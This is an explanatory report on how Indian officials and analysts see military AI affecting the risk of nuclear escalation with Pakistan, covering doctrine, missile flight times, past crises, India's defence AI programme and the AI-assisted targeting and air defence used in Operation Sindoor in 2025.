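# Indian official and expert views on military AI and nuclear escalation with Pakistan

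## Before 2018: nuclear doctrine, past crises and decision time

India and Pakistan have been open nuclear powers since May 1998, when both tested weapons within three weeks of each other. They share a long border and a dispute over Kashmir, and have since fought a small war and gone through a series of crises, most of which began with a terrorist attack on Indian targets. Since 2018 India has also been introducing military AI, meaning machine-learning and other automated systems for intelligence, targeting, air defence, planning or weapons. Indian ministers, officers, diplomats and researchers disagree about how this affects the risk of nuclear escalation, in which a crisis or conventional war leads to nuclear threats, alerts or use. Much of the disagreement is about decision time, the time leaders or commanders have to respond after learning of an event.

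Indian concern about military automation predates current AI. In 1988 K. N. Singh, a junior foreign minister, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that command and control systems "stand in danger of becoming increasingly automated". Topychkanov (2020) quotes the speech in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* as evidence that India has long linked computers to nuclear danger.

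Much of the Indian debate comes from five institutions. The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO) is the government's weapons developer. The Defence Ministry funds the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (MP-IDSA), and the Centre for Land Warfare Studies (CLAWS) is the Army's think tank. The United Service Institution of India (USI) is a society of serving and retired officers with close ties to the forces. The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) is a private think tank that works with the Foreign Ministry on conferences.

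### Two doctrines

The Prime Minister's Office (2003) released India's brief public nuclear doctrine on 4 January 2003, after a meeting of the cabinet's security committee. India will keep a "credible minimum deterrent", roughly an arsenal large enough to make retaliation believable and no larger. Under its policy of no first use, it will use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack on its territory or on its forces anywhere. As an exception, India keeps the option of a nuclear reply to a major chemical or biological attack. Retaliation to a first strike "will be massive and designed to inflict unacceptable damage".

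Only the Political Council of the Nuclear Command Authority, a civilian body chaired by the prime minister, can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. An Executive Council, chaired by the national security adviser, advises it and carries out its decisions. The committee also approved alternate chains of command for retaliation in case those in the first chain are killed.

Pakistan makes no such pledge and prefers ambiguity. Its policy of full-spectrum deterrence uses the nuclear threat to deter both conventional and nuclear attack. Khalid Kidwai, an adviser to Pakistan's nuclear command body, set out the policy in a speech, *25 years of Yom Takbeer* (2023). As quoted by USI of India, he said the weapons cover ranges "from 0 meters to 2,750 kilometers" and yields at the strategic, operational and tactical levels. Kidwai added that Pakistan has enough weapons to deter India's massive retaliation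 too.

India and Pakistan have nuclear arsenals of similar size but plan very differently. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026), Rakesh Sood, a former Indian diplomat who spent decades on these questions, argues that India can meet most threats with conventional forces and needs nuclear weapons only because China and Pakistan have them. Pakistan, in his view, believes that it would lose a long conventional war and wants nuclear weapons to cancel out that disadvantage. Kidwai called them "The Great Equalizer" in *The Future of Deterrence and Emerging Challenges* (2025), a speech at the Institute of Strategic Studies Islamabad. They can offset Pakistan's disadvantage only if India believes that Pakistan might use them fairly early, meaning that Pakistan's nuclear threshold, the point at which it would use them, is low or at least uncertain.

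If Pakistan fired one small nuclear weapon at an Indian armoured column on Pakistani soil, India's doctrine would call for massive retaliation, and Pakistan could then destroy Indian cities with its remaining nuclear weapons. The government has kept the word "massive", although Rajagopalan (2016), in *India's Nuclear Doctrine Debate*, found that almost all Indian strategists reject it, including those who like the rest of the doctrine.

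### How many minutes

*Early Warning in South Asia*, by the physicists Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003), considers a missile fired from Pakistan's Sargodha air base at New Delhi, 581 km away. To cover that distance most efficiently, the missile must be moving at 2.37 km per second, at 45 degrees to the ground, when its engine cuts out. Its horizontal speed is 2.37 × cos 45°, or about 1.68 km per second. The Earth's curvature hardly matters over so short a range, so the time of free flight is the distance divided by the horizontal speed, or about 347 seconds. Adding a minute for the engine burn and another for re-entry gives a total of 467 seconds, a little under eight minutes.

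An attacker can shorten the flight to about 300 seconds, according to the physicists' numerical model, by using more speed and a flatter path.

Detecting the missile and confirming the warning would take up some of that time. An Israeli-made Green Pine radar, which India had bought, would detect the missile about 90 seconds after launch. Someone would then have to confirm that the signal was real, and American procedure allowed three minutes for this.

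| | Efficient path | Flat path |
|---|---|---|
| Total flight | 467 s | 300 s |
| Left after radar detection | 377 s | 210 s |
| Left after a three-minute check | 197 s | 30 s |

The prime minister would therefore have between half a minute and three and a quarter minutes to decide, minus the time it takes to reach him or her. Three minutes is also an optimistic estimate for checking a warning. In 1980 American officers needed eight minutes to establish that one warning was false, longer than either flight in the table. Mian and colleagues concluded that leaders would have no time to consult and that "any response would have to be predetermined and automatic". In a newspaper article the next year, *When early warning is no warning* (2004), they urged both countries to give up early-warning systems, because having no alarm is better than having a false one that nobody has time to check.

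In *Night of Murder*, Jeffrey Lewis estimates similar flight times for newer missiles, with a Pakistani Shaheen reaching New Delhi in about seven minutes and an Indian Pralay reaching Islamabad in under six.

### Why a retaliator can wait

Under no first use, India does not have to act before the missile lands, although the calculations above assume that it does. The short flight time is catastrophic for the people of Delhi, but it does not set a deadline for the nuclear decision. If radar shows a launch and New Delhi waits, it avoids starting a war over a false alarm and can still retaliate after a real attack with whatever forces survive. That retaliation would do as much damage the next day as in the seventh minute.

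India's no-first-use pledge depends on the survival of enough weapons and of somebody entitled to order their use. The 1999 draft of the doctrine, which the Arms Control Association's *India's Draft Nuclear Doctrine* reproduces, already called for forces that could survive a first strike and gave release authority to the prime minister "or the designated successor(s)". Sood quotes George Fernandes, then defence minister, as saying in December 2001: "We could take a strike, survive, and then hit back." Rediff's *India not to review no-first-use of nuclear weapons policy* (2003) reports that when experts called for an end to the pledge in January 2003, Fernandes replied that India would keep it because it had an adequate capacity to strike back.

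Supporters of the policy see other benefits in it. Rajagopalan reports analyst Manpreet Sethi's argument that a force built only for retaliation does not need hair-trigger alert, and that India can keep its weapons disassembled in peacetime. K. Subrahmanyam, the best-known Indian strategist of his generation, argued against striking first on warning of an attack because the enemy may still change its mind at the last moment, and a pre-emptive strike removes that chance.

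I would be a mistake to stretch this reasoning to cover everything.

India's no-first-use policy removes the time pressure only from the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Air-defence crews, and officers deciding whether to disperse missiles or fire interceptors, still have only minutes. Mian and colleagues pointed out that the other side might not easily distinguish an interceptor from a nuclear attack on radar. The policy also doesn't remove the time pressure on Pakistan's leaders, who have made no such pledge and may fear losing their weapons on the ground.

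### Doubts about survival and about the pledge

Bharat Karnad, the most persistent Indian critic of no first use, argues in a passage that Rajagopalan quotes that the policy suits only a country with "extreme confidence" in the survival of its forces and in its crisis management. He also argues that India's bureaucracy could not handle a nuclear strike.

Newer technology has given that criticism more force. Raja Menon, a retired rear admiral, argues in ThePrint's *India’s nuclear doctrine was built for 2003* (2026) that constant satellite surveillance, AI-driven tracking and accurate conventional missiles now threaten even mobile launchers. If India expected to lose its land-based weapons, it would again face pressure to act early, and the minutes in the table would matter again. Menon concedes that Pakistan has no such capability today, but the fear is that China will supply it. He favours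 more missile submarines, which are much harder to find. Sood describes India's missile submarine force as still a work in progress, with the second boat entering service only in August 2024.

Dual-use missiles can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so the side under attack cannot tell which is coming. The same uncertainty applies to the vehicles that carry them. Anubhav Shankar Goswami, in ThePrint's *Why compressed nuclear decision times should worry both India and Pakistan* (2026), gives the example of the Babur-3 cruise missile, which Pakistan is likely to put on ordinary diesel submarines. An Indian captain hunting such a submarine in a conventional war might be about to sink part of Pakistan's nuclear deterrent, and Pakistan might see the hunt as an attack on that deterrent whatever the captain intended.

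The Bharatiya Janata Party promised in its 2014 manifesto to "revise and update" India's nuclear doctrine, though its leaders quickly denied that they would drop the pledge of no first use. In 2016 Defence Minister Manohar Parrikar publicly asked why India should bind itself, while insisting, according to Open's *India's Nuclear Doctrine*, that this was a personal view and that policy had not changed. Rajnath Singh, a later defence minister, went further at the Pokhran test site on 16 August 2019. According to The Hindu (2019), Singh wrote that India had strictly adhered to no first use but that "what happens in future depends on the circumstances", and did not describe this as a personal view.

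The scholars Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang had already detected an Indian "flirtation with preemptive counterforce", meaning strikes to destroy Pakistan's nuclear weapons before it could use them. Lewis finds their case persuasive but records that many Indian experts accuse them of cherry-picking. Official restatements of India's no-first-use pledge support the Indian critics. General Anil Chauhan, the chief of defence staff, reaffirmed the pledge in June 2024, as Aviation & Defence Universe's *Uniqueness of India’s nuclear trajectory* (2024) reports, and the Government of India's *Statement by India* (2026) reaffirmed it at the Conference on Disarmament. But a pledge steadies a crisis only to the extent that the other side believes it, and Rajesh Basrur, who supports India's restraint, accepts that no country can rely on another's declaration of no first use.

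### What India learned from five crises

Sood's history of the crises reads as a long search for something India could do to Pakistan without setting off a nuclear exchange.

In 1999 Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied heights near Kargil. India fought uphill to remove them and used its air force, which had orders not to cross the line. India kept fighting even after Pakistan's foreign secretary spoke of using "any weapon in our arsenal". Pakistan withdrew under American pressure, and the conflict showed that a limited war between nuclear powers was possible.

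After gunmen attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001, India mobilised its army, but the reserve formations took more than a month to get into position. By then Pakistan had deployed and the United States had stepped in. The standoff ended without war, after 798 Indian casualties and a cost of about 65 billion rupees. The slow mobilisation led Indian officers to discuss quick, shallow attacks by smaller formations, an idea known as Cold Start. The government said it had never adopted the plan, but Pakistan cited it to justify short-range nuclear weapons for battlefield use, such as the 70 km Nasr.

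India did not use force after gunmen from the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba killed 174 people in Mumbai in November 2008. Some of the people Sood spoke to in Delhi attributed this restraint to Pakistan's nuclear threat, while others thought India lacked the means to hit the group's leaders precisely. The second explanation matters for military AI because better intelligence and targeting would remove that obstacle.

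In September 2016, after militants killed nineteen soldiers at Uri, five Indian teams crossed the Line of Control at night and returned before dawn. India told Pakistan's military that the operation was over. Pakistan denied that the raid had happened, which spared it from having to respond.

Nuclear escalation was a much greater concern in the 2019 crisis. On 14 February a suicide bomber killed at least forty Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir. Twelve days later Indian aircraft bombed what India called a militant training camp at Balakot, well inside Pakistan and outside the disputed territory. India stressed that it had chosen a "non-military" target. Pakistani aircraft struck back the next morning, and Pakistan captured an Indian pilot during the air battle.

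The same day, 27 February, a Pakistani military spokesman drew attention to a meeting of the country's nuclear command body. Pakistan's foreign secretary told the American, British and French ambassadors that India had moved a missile unit towards the border. Sood notes that the Prithvi can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, although India had announced in 2013 that its shortest-range version would carry only conventional ones. Lewis cites several reports that Prime Minister Narendra Modi considered a strike with six, nine or twelve missiles if the pilot was not returned, and writes that Pakistani officials said they would have answered "three times over".

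Each government then told American officials of its fears. Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, later wrote that Indian officials had told him Pakistan was preparing for a nuclear attack and that India was considering its own escalation. Pakistan's army chief told John Bolton, the national security adviser, that India had moved first to deploy nuclear weapons. Pompeo recalled that American diplomats needed "a few hours" to convince each government that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. Sood suspects some exaggeration, and it is possible that neither government raised the readiness of its nuclear forces. But each may have had reason to claim that the other had, because nuclear alarm was the surest way to bring in the Americans. If Pompeo's timing is roughly right, correcting the mistake took many times longer than a missile's flight. On 28 February Pakistan announced the pilot's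 release.

Modi's government said it had called Pakistan's nuclear bluff. Indians more widely concluded that there is room to use force below the nuclear threshold, and India acted on this conclusion again, on a larger scale, in May 2025. Kidwai drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. He insisted that Pakistan's response in 2019 had restored stability and that "no new normal was allowed to prevail". Sood calls this self-congratulatory but is also cautious about the Indian conclusion, because the crises involved terrorism, limited strikes and one small mountain war, and none of them shows where Pakistan's threshold lies. Sood adds that India cannot claim its strikes have changed Pakistan's behaviour.

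### The safeguards

The two governments have a few standing arrangements to keep an accident or a misunderstanding from growing:

- Under an agreement of 1988, neither may attack the other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of these every 1 January. They did so even in 2002, with their armies facing each other.
- Since 2005 they have had an agreement to give advance notice of ballistic missile flight tests.
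- On 21 February 2007 they signed an agreement on reducing the risk from accidents relating to nuclear weapons.
- Hotlines connect military and political leaders. The two directors general of military operations, the officers who run each army's operations, talked during the Kargil fighting and again after the 2016 raid.

Mian and Ramana, in *MAD*, thought this was little to show for almost ten years of nuclear talks. The list also has an obvious gap, because the notification agreement covers ballistic missile tests but not accidental launches or cruise missiles. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. According to Pakistani times given in the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar*, it crossed the border at 18:46:45 and crashed near Mian Channu at 18:50:29, which gave Pakistani officers 224 seconds to work out what it was.

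## 2018 to 2024: the defence AI programme and the first warnings about escalation

In February 2018, a year before the Balakot strikes, the Defence Ministry set up a task force on AI in national security. N. Chandrasekaran, who runs Tata Sons, the holding company of one of India's largest business groups, chaired it. According to Force, an Indian defence magazine, the task force had eighteen members. They included officers from the three services, the national cyber security coordinator, the head of state-owned Bharat Electronics, representatives of the space agency and the Atomic Energy Commission, academics, and think-tank researchers. In the order creating the group, officials wrote that AI could drive economic growth and had "potential to provide military superiority".

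The ministry published the group's goals in May 2018, when Defence Minister Nirmala Sitharaman opened a workshop on possible uses of AI. The official text, carried in 5 Dariya News' *Nirmala Sitharaman Inaugurates Workshop on AI in National Security and Defence* (2018), lists eight goals. The first was "to establish tactical deterrent in the region", and the third was "to mitigate catastrophic risk". The ministry defined neither phrase. The first presumably referred to discouraging limited attacks by Pakistan or China. The second could have referred to anything from a software failure to a war.

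In the terms of reference, the ministry asked how India could become "a significant power of AI in defence", specifically in "aviation, naval, land systems, cyber, nuclear and biological warfare". NDTV used the same list when it reported that the government was studying military uses of AI. The ministry wanted recommendations for both offensive and defensive needs, and on arrangements for AI safety.

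Sitharaman received the finished report on 30 June 2018. In a release that day, carried in *Defence sector to use AI/ML*, the ministry described the recommendations in nearly the same words as the original brief. The phrase about nuclear warfare therefore came from the ministry's request and is poor evidence of what the task force found. It could refer to robots for contaminated ground as easily as to anything involving missile launches. In March, Subhash Bhamre, a junior defence minister, had given Parliament more routine examples. His written answer, the Indian Ministry of Defence's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), lists drones, robotics, decision support and logistics.

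The ministry named the United States, China, Japan, Germany and Russia for study, but not Pakistan. India was comparing itself with the leaders in AI. R. Shashank Reddy of the think tank Carnegie India, a member of the task force, complained in *India Takes the First Step to Building an AI Vision* (2018) that a separate civilian task force had treated national security in a "perfunctory manner". Reddy wanted that task force's views on how the armed forces could work with private companies.

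The Army published a Land Warfare Doctrine the same year. Saima Sial, a Pakistani analyst writing for CISS, a think tank in Islamabad, says it stresses AI-driven integration of forces, hybrid warfare and the prospect of fighting on several fronts. She cites nothing in the doctrine about using AI to fight faster, so her account is weak evidence that the Army was already planning to do so.

### The order of February 2019

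On 8 February 2019, six days before the Pulwama bombing, the ministry issued *Implementation of the recommendations of the multi-stakeholder Task Force* (2019). The order created the Defence AI Council (DAIC) to set direction and the Defence AI Project Agency (DAIPA) to carry out projects.

| | DAIC | DAIPA |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Defence minister | Secretary for defence production |
| Other members | Three service chiefs; defence secretary; heads of defence production, DRDO and the Integrated Defence Staff; a financial adviser; national cyber security coordinator; people from industry and universities | Three representatives of the service headquarters; a senior defence production official; people from the Integrated Defence Staff, DRDO, state-owned arms companies, industry and universities |
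| Main duties | Strategic direction, data sharing, partnerships with industry, advice on acquiring technology, review of ethics and safety | Common software and standards, ranking of projects, funding by milestone, checks on delivery and adoption |

The council was to meet twice a year, with extra meetings if needed.

Each service headquarters had to set aside Rs 100 crore (one billion rupees, or roughly $15 million) a year for five years from its own budget for AI applications. The ministry would give DAIPA the same amount, bringing the total across the three services and DAIPA to Rs 400 crore a year. The task force had recommended Rs 1,000 crore a year for five years, according to a ministerial reply in Indian Defence Industries' *DPSUs Complete 26 of 61 AI projects*.

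The ministry calls AI a "force multiplier" in the order, meaning that it lets the same troops and weapons achieve more, and tells every defence organisation to build AI into its strategy. The phrase describes only the effect on India's own forces. Pakistan's nuclear policy exists to offset India's conventional advantage, so anything that strengthens India's conventional forces could also give Pakistan a reason to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a conflict.

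The order requires DAIC to review the "ethical, safe, secure and privacy assured usage" of AI, but it does not contain the words "escalation", "Pakistan" or "nuclear". The word "deterrent" appears in a duty to deter "social and technology misuse". Neither the Foreign Ministry nor the Atomic Energy Commission, which had a seat on the task force, has one on either body. The national security adviser, who chairs the Executive Council of the Nuclear Command Authority, is listed only as a recipient of a copy.

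Governments don't normally set out nuclear policy in an order about committees and budgets, and India manages its nuclear forces through a separate chain of authority, so the omission may mean little. Even so, the ministers and officers responsible for reviewing the safety of military AI had no explicit instruction to consider how it might affect a crisis with Pakistan.

### Projects and principles

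Ajay Bhatt, then a junior defence minister, told Parliament on 28 March 2022 that state-owned arms companies had finished 26 of 61 planned AI projects. By 1 August he reported that 40 of 70 were finished, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology* (2022). Bhatt also said that the ministry's production department had earmarked Rs 100 crore a year for the armed forces' AI projects. Neither reply gave the amount spent or the number of times DAIC had met.

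The project count is a crude measure, because AI projects vary so much in size and each counts as one. Indian Defence Industries' *Defence in Parliament* reports that the government approved Rs 73.9 crore for AI to help analyse intercepted signals, and Rs 1.8 crore for a network of infrared sensors to detect intruders.

The Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (CAIR), a DRDO laboratory in Bengaluru, does the signals work. Much of what CAIR builds handles information. Its AINCO (AI for Net Centric Operations) software gathers reports into a knowledge base, draws inferences from them and links related events. Another system, described in Topychkanov's volume, stores, filters and combines tactical data and displays it to help commanders decide. CAIR also works on robots and on software that recognises targets in images.

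These systems can affect decision time even without authority to fire. If software finds a missile launcher in ten minutes where analysts needed a day, commanders have more time to consider how to respond. They also gain an opportunity to strike the launcher, which may disappear when it moves. Whether the software slows a crisis or speeds it up depends on whether the extra time or the pressure to strike before the launcher moves matters more at that point.

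The government gave more attention to whether the systems would work. On 17 October 2024 General Chauhan, the chief of defence staff, and DRDO chairman Samir Kamat launched a framework for Evaluating Trustworthy AI (ETAI), which DRDO (2024) describes as a risk-based assessment for defence. A DRDO laboratory, the Scientific Analysis Group, developed it around five principles:

- reliability and robustness
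- safety and security
- transparency
- fairness
- privacy

Accompanying guidelines give developers and evaluators specific measures for meeting them. Chauhan said AI systems must work as intended and withstand enemy attacks. Kamat said reliability and robustness were essential to prevent "mission failures and unintended consequences".

The five principles are relevant to nuclear risk to some extent, since a reliable sensor raises fewer false alarms and a secure one is harder to fool. But they concern the quality of a system. A targeting system could meet all five and work as designed, and that effectiveness could convince Pakistan that India was about to destroy its missiles.

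Officials have since been frank about the technical limits. According to ThePrint's *India developing lethal autonomous weapon systems, database of citizens' crime risk* (2026), the ministry told a parliamentary committee that machine-learning techniques "are not amenable to verified decision-making" and were likely to produce "unintended outcomes". It favoured "semi-automatic control", with AI making recommendations. The ministry also listed lethal autonomous weapons among DRDO's research areas and called such weapons a force multiplier, the phrase it had used for AI in 2019.

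### An edge or a danger?

Indian institutes were publishing on AI and nuclear weapons by early 2019. Topychkanov lists a 2018 MP-IDSA paper on AI and future warfare and two pieces from February 2019, one for CLAWS on the "AI–nuclear menace" and one for ORF on emerging technologies and India's deterrent. His 2020 volume, which grew out of a February 2019 workshop in Colombo, includes two chapters by Indian authors. He thought the subject was underexplored, and noted that researchers in India and Pakistan generally avoid discussing nuclear use or accidents involving their own country because they may seem to be exposing its weaknesses.

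Kritika Roy, then at MP-IDSA, wrote the first Indian chapter. She considers missile defence a good candidate for automation because an interceptor has to respond at once. She thinks fully autonomous offensive weapons are much more dangerous, since an opponent may fear them enough to strike first. Roy also wants people to keep making the difficult judgements, and cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a computer's warning of an attack was a false alarm.

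Roy also takes a warning from the stock market. On 6 May 2010, trading programs in the United States began reacting to one another unexpectedly, and share prices collapsed, with an estimated loss of $1 trillion. She asks the reader to imagine the same thing happening with autonomous weapons on a battlefield. The problem is hard for India and Pakistan because neither can test its software against the other's. An Indian system tested under a framework like ETAI might prove reliable by itself and still react unpredictably to a Pakistani one.

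Roy has Pakistan and China in mind, and sees AI as both an advantage and a danger. The benefits she lists for India include better information, better decisions, faster engagement and help with verifying what other countries are doing. The dangers include an arms race, false beliefs about a rival's capabilities that lead to a pre-emptive strike, and an enemy deceiving the software or corrupting the data it learns from. Faster engagement is useful against an incoming missile, but it is hard to reconcile with the Petrov story, in which Petrov's judgement mattered because he had time to doubt the machine.

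At the time, Roy thought most of this was far off. She expected machine learning to take many years, and probably "another revolution in AI", to reach the most critical systems, partly because Indian military procurement is so averse to risk. That revolution came quickly. Her point about procurement has held up better, since the ministry still listed autonomous weapons under research in its evidence to the committee in 2026.

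Even uses of AI that look harmless may affect a crisis. Roy counts logistics among the areas where AI could help India. In another chapter, the Brussels researcher Maaike Verbruggen observes that planning software had already greatly shortened deployment times by the 1990–91 Gulf War, and argues that faster deployment leaves civilian leaders less time to consult. India's mobilisation after the December 2001 attack on parliament lends this some support, because it was slow enough for American diplomats to step in. An army that could deploy in a few days would have been more useful to Indian commanders but left the diplomats much less time.

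In the second Indian chapter, Sanatan Kulshrestha, a retired Indian rear admiral, thinks that swarms of cooperating drones, armed with new explosives made from extremely fine particles, could do as much damage as a nuclear attack without the radiation, and might replace short-range nuclear weapons on the battlefield. He presents this as a danger that calls for international safeguards, but he also wants India to have robotic sentinels on its borders, where it has disputes with two neighbours.

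The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT. Kulshrestha cites one forecast that the new materials will double explosive power, and a far more optimistic one that they will deliver the same power from a hundredth of the mass. If each drone carried five kilograms of explosive, matching Hiroshima would take 1.5 million drones on the first forecast and 30,000 on the second. His comparison with nuclear weapons works better for particular military targets, because accurate weapons can disable a column of tanks with far less explosive power than a nuclear weapon has.

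A drone swarm that could match the effect of a small nuclear weapon would appeal to India because using it would not break India's no-first-use pledge. But under full-spectrum deterrence, Pakistan threatens a nuclear response to conventional attacks too. Pakistan might well treat such a swarm as a nuclear weapon, so India could cross Pakistan's nuclear threshold while keeping its own pledge.

The contributors to the volume did not think AI could cause a nuclear war in the region in the foreseeable future, because India and Pakistan had so few military applications of it. But most thought adding AI to nuclear forces could affect stability. It might improve early warning and make each country feel safer, but it might also make hidden weapons easier to find and so add to the pressure to use them early. Some contributors wanted a binding treaty to limit military AI, while others thought India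 and Pakistan could more realistically start by discussing their doctrines and capabilities.

### The BrahMos accident

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile from Sirsa, in the north of the country. It flew 124 km into Pakistani airspace before it crashed. Two days later the Defence Ministry expressed regret and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. The explanation changed in August, when the Air Force dismissed three officers after an inquiry found that they had not followed standard operating procedures.

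Pakistan did not retaliate. Writing for CISS, Sial calls the launch "supposedly accidental" and argues that the result could have been catastrophic if Pakistan's early-warning and air-defence systems had been able to act on a threat autonomously. The danger would be greater still under a policy of launch on warning, under which a country fires its nuclear weapons when its sensors indicate an attack, before anything has landed. Sial thinks that better AI-assisted warning could tempt India to adopt such a policy, and she doubts that India's pledge of no first use is firm.

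The Indian answer is that under India's no-first-use policy, a radar warning does not justify a launch, however good the warning is. Sial cites Rajnath Singh's 2019 remark as a reason to doubt that the policy will last.

The catastrophe Sial describes would require an automatic system that was allowed to strike back. Two years earlier, Roy had distinguished this kind of offensive automation from defensive automation. A defensive system, able only to shoot at the incoming missile, might have destroyed the BrahMos over open country and left the two governments with a diplomatic quarrel. A system that could strike back at Sirsa would have started a battle over what the Indian inquiry judged to be a mistake by three officers.

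Automated interception has risks of its own, since a system that shoots at stray missiles could also shoot at an airliner. Pakistani officers showed restraint in March 2022, but that was in peacetime, when a single missile made little sense as an attack. If the same missile had crossed the border on 27 February 2019, with an Indian pilot in captivity and both governments worried about nuclear preparations, the officers would have had the same 224 seconds to interpret it and much more reason to think it was an attack. Software that could quickly establish that only one missile was coming might have helped them.

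## 2025: Operation Sindoor and the official case for speed

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed twenty-six civilians at a picnic spot near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which called the attack a false-flag operation. India suspended the two countries' treaty on sharing the rivers of the Indus basin, prepared for two weeks, and then began Operation Sindoor.

### Four days in May

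Early on 7 May India attacked nine sites that it described as terrorist bases, including the headquarters of Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed. The attack lasted twenty-five minutes. India then told Pakistan's director general of military operations that it had hit no military targets and that the operation was over unless Pakistan escalated. Sood thinks the fighting could have ended there. Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian aircraft, so each government had a success to announce. But Pakistan also reported thirty-one civilian deaths and promised to retaliate.

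That night Pakistan launched drones and missiles at fifteen places in northern and western India, according to PIB, the government's Press Information Bureau. India attacked air-defence radars the next morning and disabled a system at Lahore. Both sides' aircraft stayed in their own airspace. On the night of 9 May Pakistan launched a heavier attack and claimed to have struck twenty-six targets, while India admitted "limited damage" at four air force stations. India responded on the morning of 10 May by attacking nine airfields, by Sood's count, and three air-defence units with cruise missiles and guided bombs. The two directors general spoke that afternoon, and a ceasefire began at 5 p.m.

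US Vice President JD Vance said on 8 May that the war was "fundamentally none of our business". Washington then saw signs of more strikes and reports that Pakistan was scheduling a meeting of its National Command Authority, which controls nuclear decisions. On 9 May, Vance called Modi to warn of a "dramatic escalation". Pakistan's defence minister said on 10 May that no meeting had taken place. Sood found no other nuclear signal in the four days, which means there was less nuclear signalling than in 2019, although the fighting was much heavier.

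### What the software did

Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the Army's information systems during the conflict, described the Army's use of AI to reporters on 6 October 2025. About 23 applications supplied a shared picture of operations, intelligence and logistics. Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) reports that the Army used AI to merge data from many sensors, assess threats and review the previous three hours of fighting. Small language models helped collate the material. A weather application forecast the wind deep inside Pakistan, which gunners needed for long-range fire.

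The targeting work relied on radio and radar emissions. A military radar or radio has a characteristic frequency and signature, and Indian agencies had recorded those of Pakistani equipment for about 26 years, along with each set's movements and unit. The Army trained a model on these records and combined it with live data to estimate where a particular piece of equipment was.

Sahni said this had shortened the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. According to ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation*, he also said the Army had kept a "human in the loop". Strictly, the term means a person must approve an action before the system carries it out. Rediff explains it more loosely, as people staying actively involved in decisions.

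Sahni said the system was 94 per cent accurate in working out "where a particular machine, such as a gun or missile unit, would be located". Many readers will have misread the figure as the share of strikes that hit their targets, especially under a headline like The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets*. Sahni is not quoted on how close a prediction had to be to count as correct, or on how many predictions the Army checked. The figure also leaves out any equipment that the software missed altogether, for instance because its crew kept the radio off.

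If the Army had acted on 200 such locations, a 94 per cent rate would have meant twelve mistakes. In an artillery duel, such mistakes mostly waste shells, but striking missile units carries a different risk. General Chauhan has said that Pakistan's missiles were dual-use, so even an Indian officer who had a missile unit's correct location would not know whether its warheads were conventional or nuclear.

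### Akashteer

Air defence was more heavily automated. Akashteer, the Army's control network for air-defence guns and missiles, combines data from several kinds of radar and passes the resulting picture to everyone from the control room to the gun crew. It connects to the Air Force's larger network, the Integrated Air Command and Control System (IACCS), which automatically sends tracking data to the weapon best placed to fire. The Tribune's *IAF-Army defence network gets major upgrade for faster response* reports that in July 2026 the two services tested an upgrade along the Pakistan front to shorten reaction times, which were already a matter of seconds.

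Chauhan gives safety as part of the reason for this. The three services had built separate networks, and without a common picture they might have shot at one another's aircraft. The government's publicity went much further. PIB's *Akashteer* describes "automated, real-time engagement decisions" and a system that "sees, decides, and strikes faster" than any other in the world. This leaves unclear whether an officer has to approve each shot.

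PIB also credits Akashteer with stopping every incoming projectile on the night of 9 May, but India admitted damage at four air stations that same night. The two official statements can't both be right, and the admission is more believable because governments rarely invent damage to their own bases.

Kritika Roy distinguishes between defensive and offensive automation. The Press Information Bureau (PIB) blurs that distinction when it presents an air-defence network as a shift "from passive defence to proactive retaliation". The phrase is probably just publicity, but Pakistani officers could take it seriously.

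### Why Chauhan thinks speed steadies a crisis

Chauhan set out the official case in a series of interviews around his retirement in May 2026. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Networked sensors tell Indian commanders within minutes what their strikes have hit and whether Pakistan's attacks have succeeded.
2. Commanders who know that a target is destroyed need not hit it again, and those who know that a Pakistani attack has failed can afford a smaller reply.
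3. Smaller strikes keep the fighting well below the nuclear threshold.
4. India can therefore choose when to stop.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. In *'This is the need of the hour'*, Chauhan told Bhattacharjya (2026) that without this knowledge India would have carried on "with that same speed and ferocity" and escalated "beyond some limits". In *The political resolve was to do something big*, he told Deshpande that India had calibrated its response because Pakistan's attacks of 8 and 9 May were not very successful. In an interview with The Week, he called "exit management" the most important strategic lesson of the conflict.

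Chauhan values fast information here, which is different from rushing to fire. India took fifteen days after Pahalgam to choose targets, move air defences and coordinate the services before it attacked, and Chauhan regards that time as well spent.

He had made the third step of the argument a year earlier at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a defence conference in Singapore. The Week's *'Both sides were rational'* reports that he told journalists "there is a lot of space before the nuclear threshold is crossed", with "lots of signaling before that". He thought people in uniform were the most rational people in a conflict because they understood that it could swing either way. He had seen both sides behave rationally throughout, and asked why they would be less rational in nuclear matters.

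At a closed session of the same conference, Chauhan gave a warning about automation and robotics that is in tension with this confidence. He said that "when fewer lives are at risk, decision-makers may act more aggressively", according to ThePrint's *CDS speaks out on Op Sindoor*. If good information helps officers control a conflict but uncrewed weapons make leaders readier to start one, India and Pakistan would have more conflicts, each somewhat safer. If each conflict were half as dangerous but conflicts came three times as often, the total danger would rise by about half.

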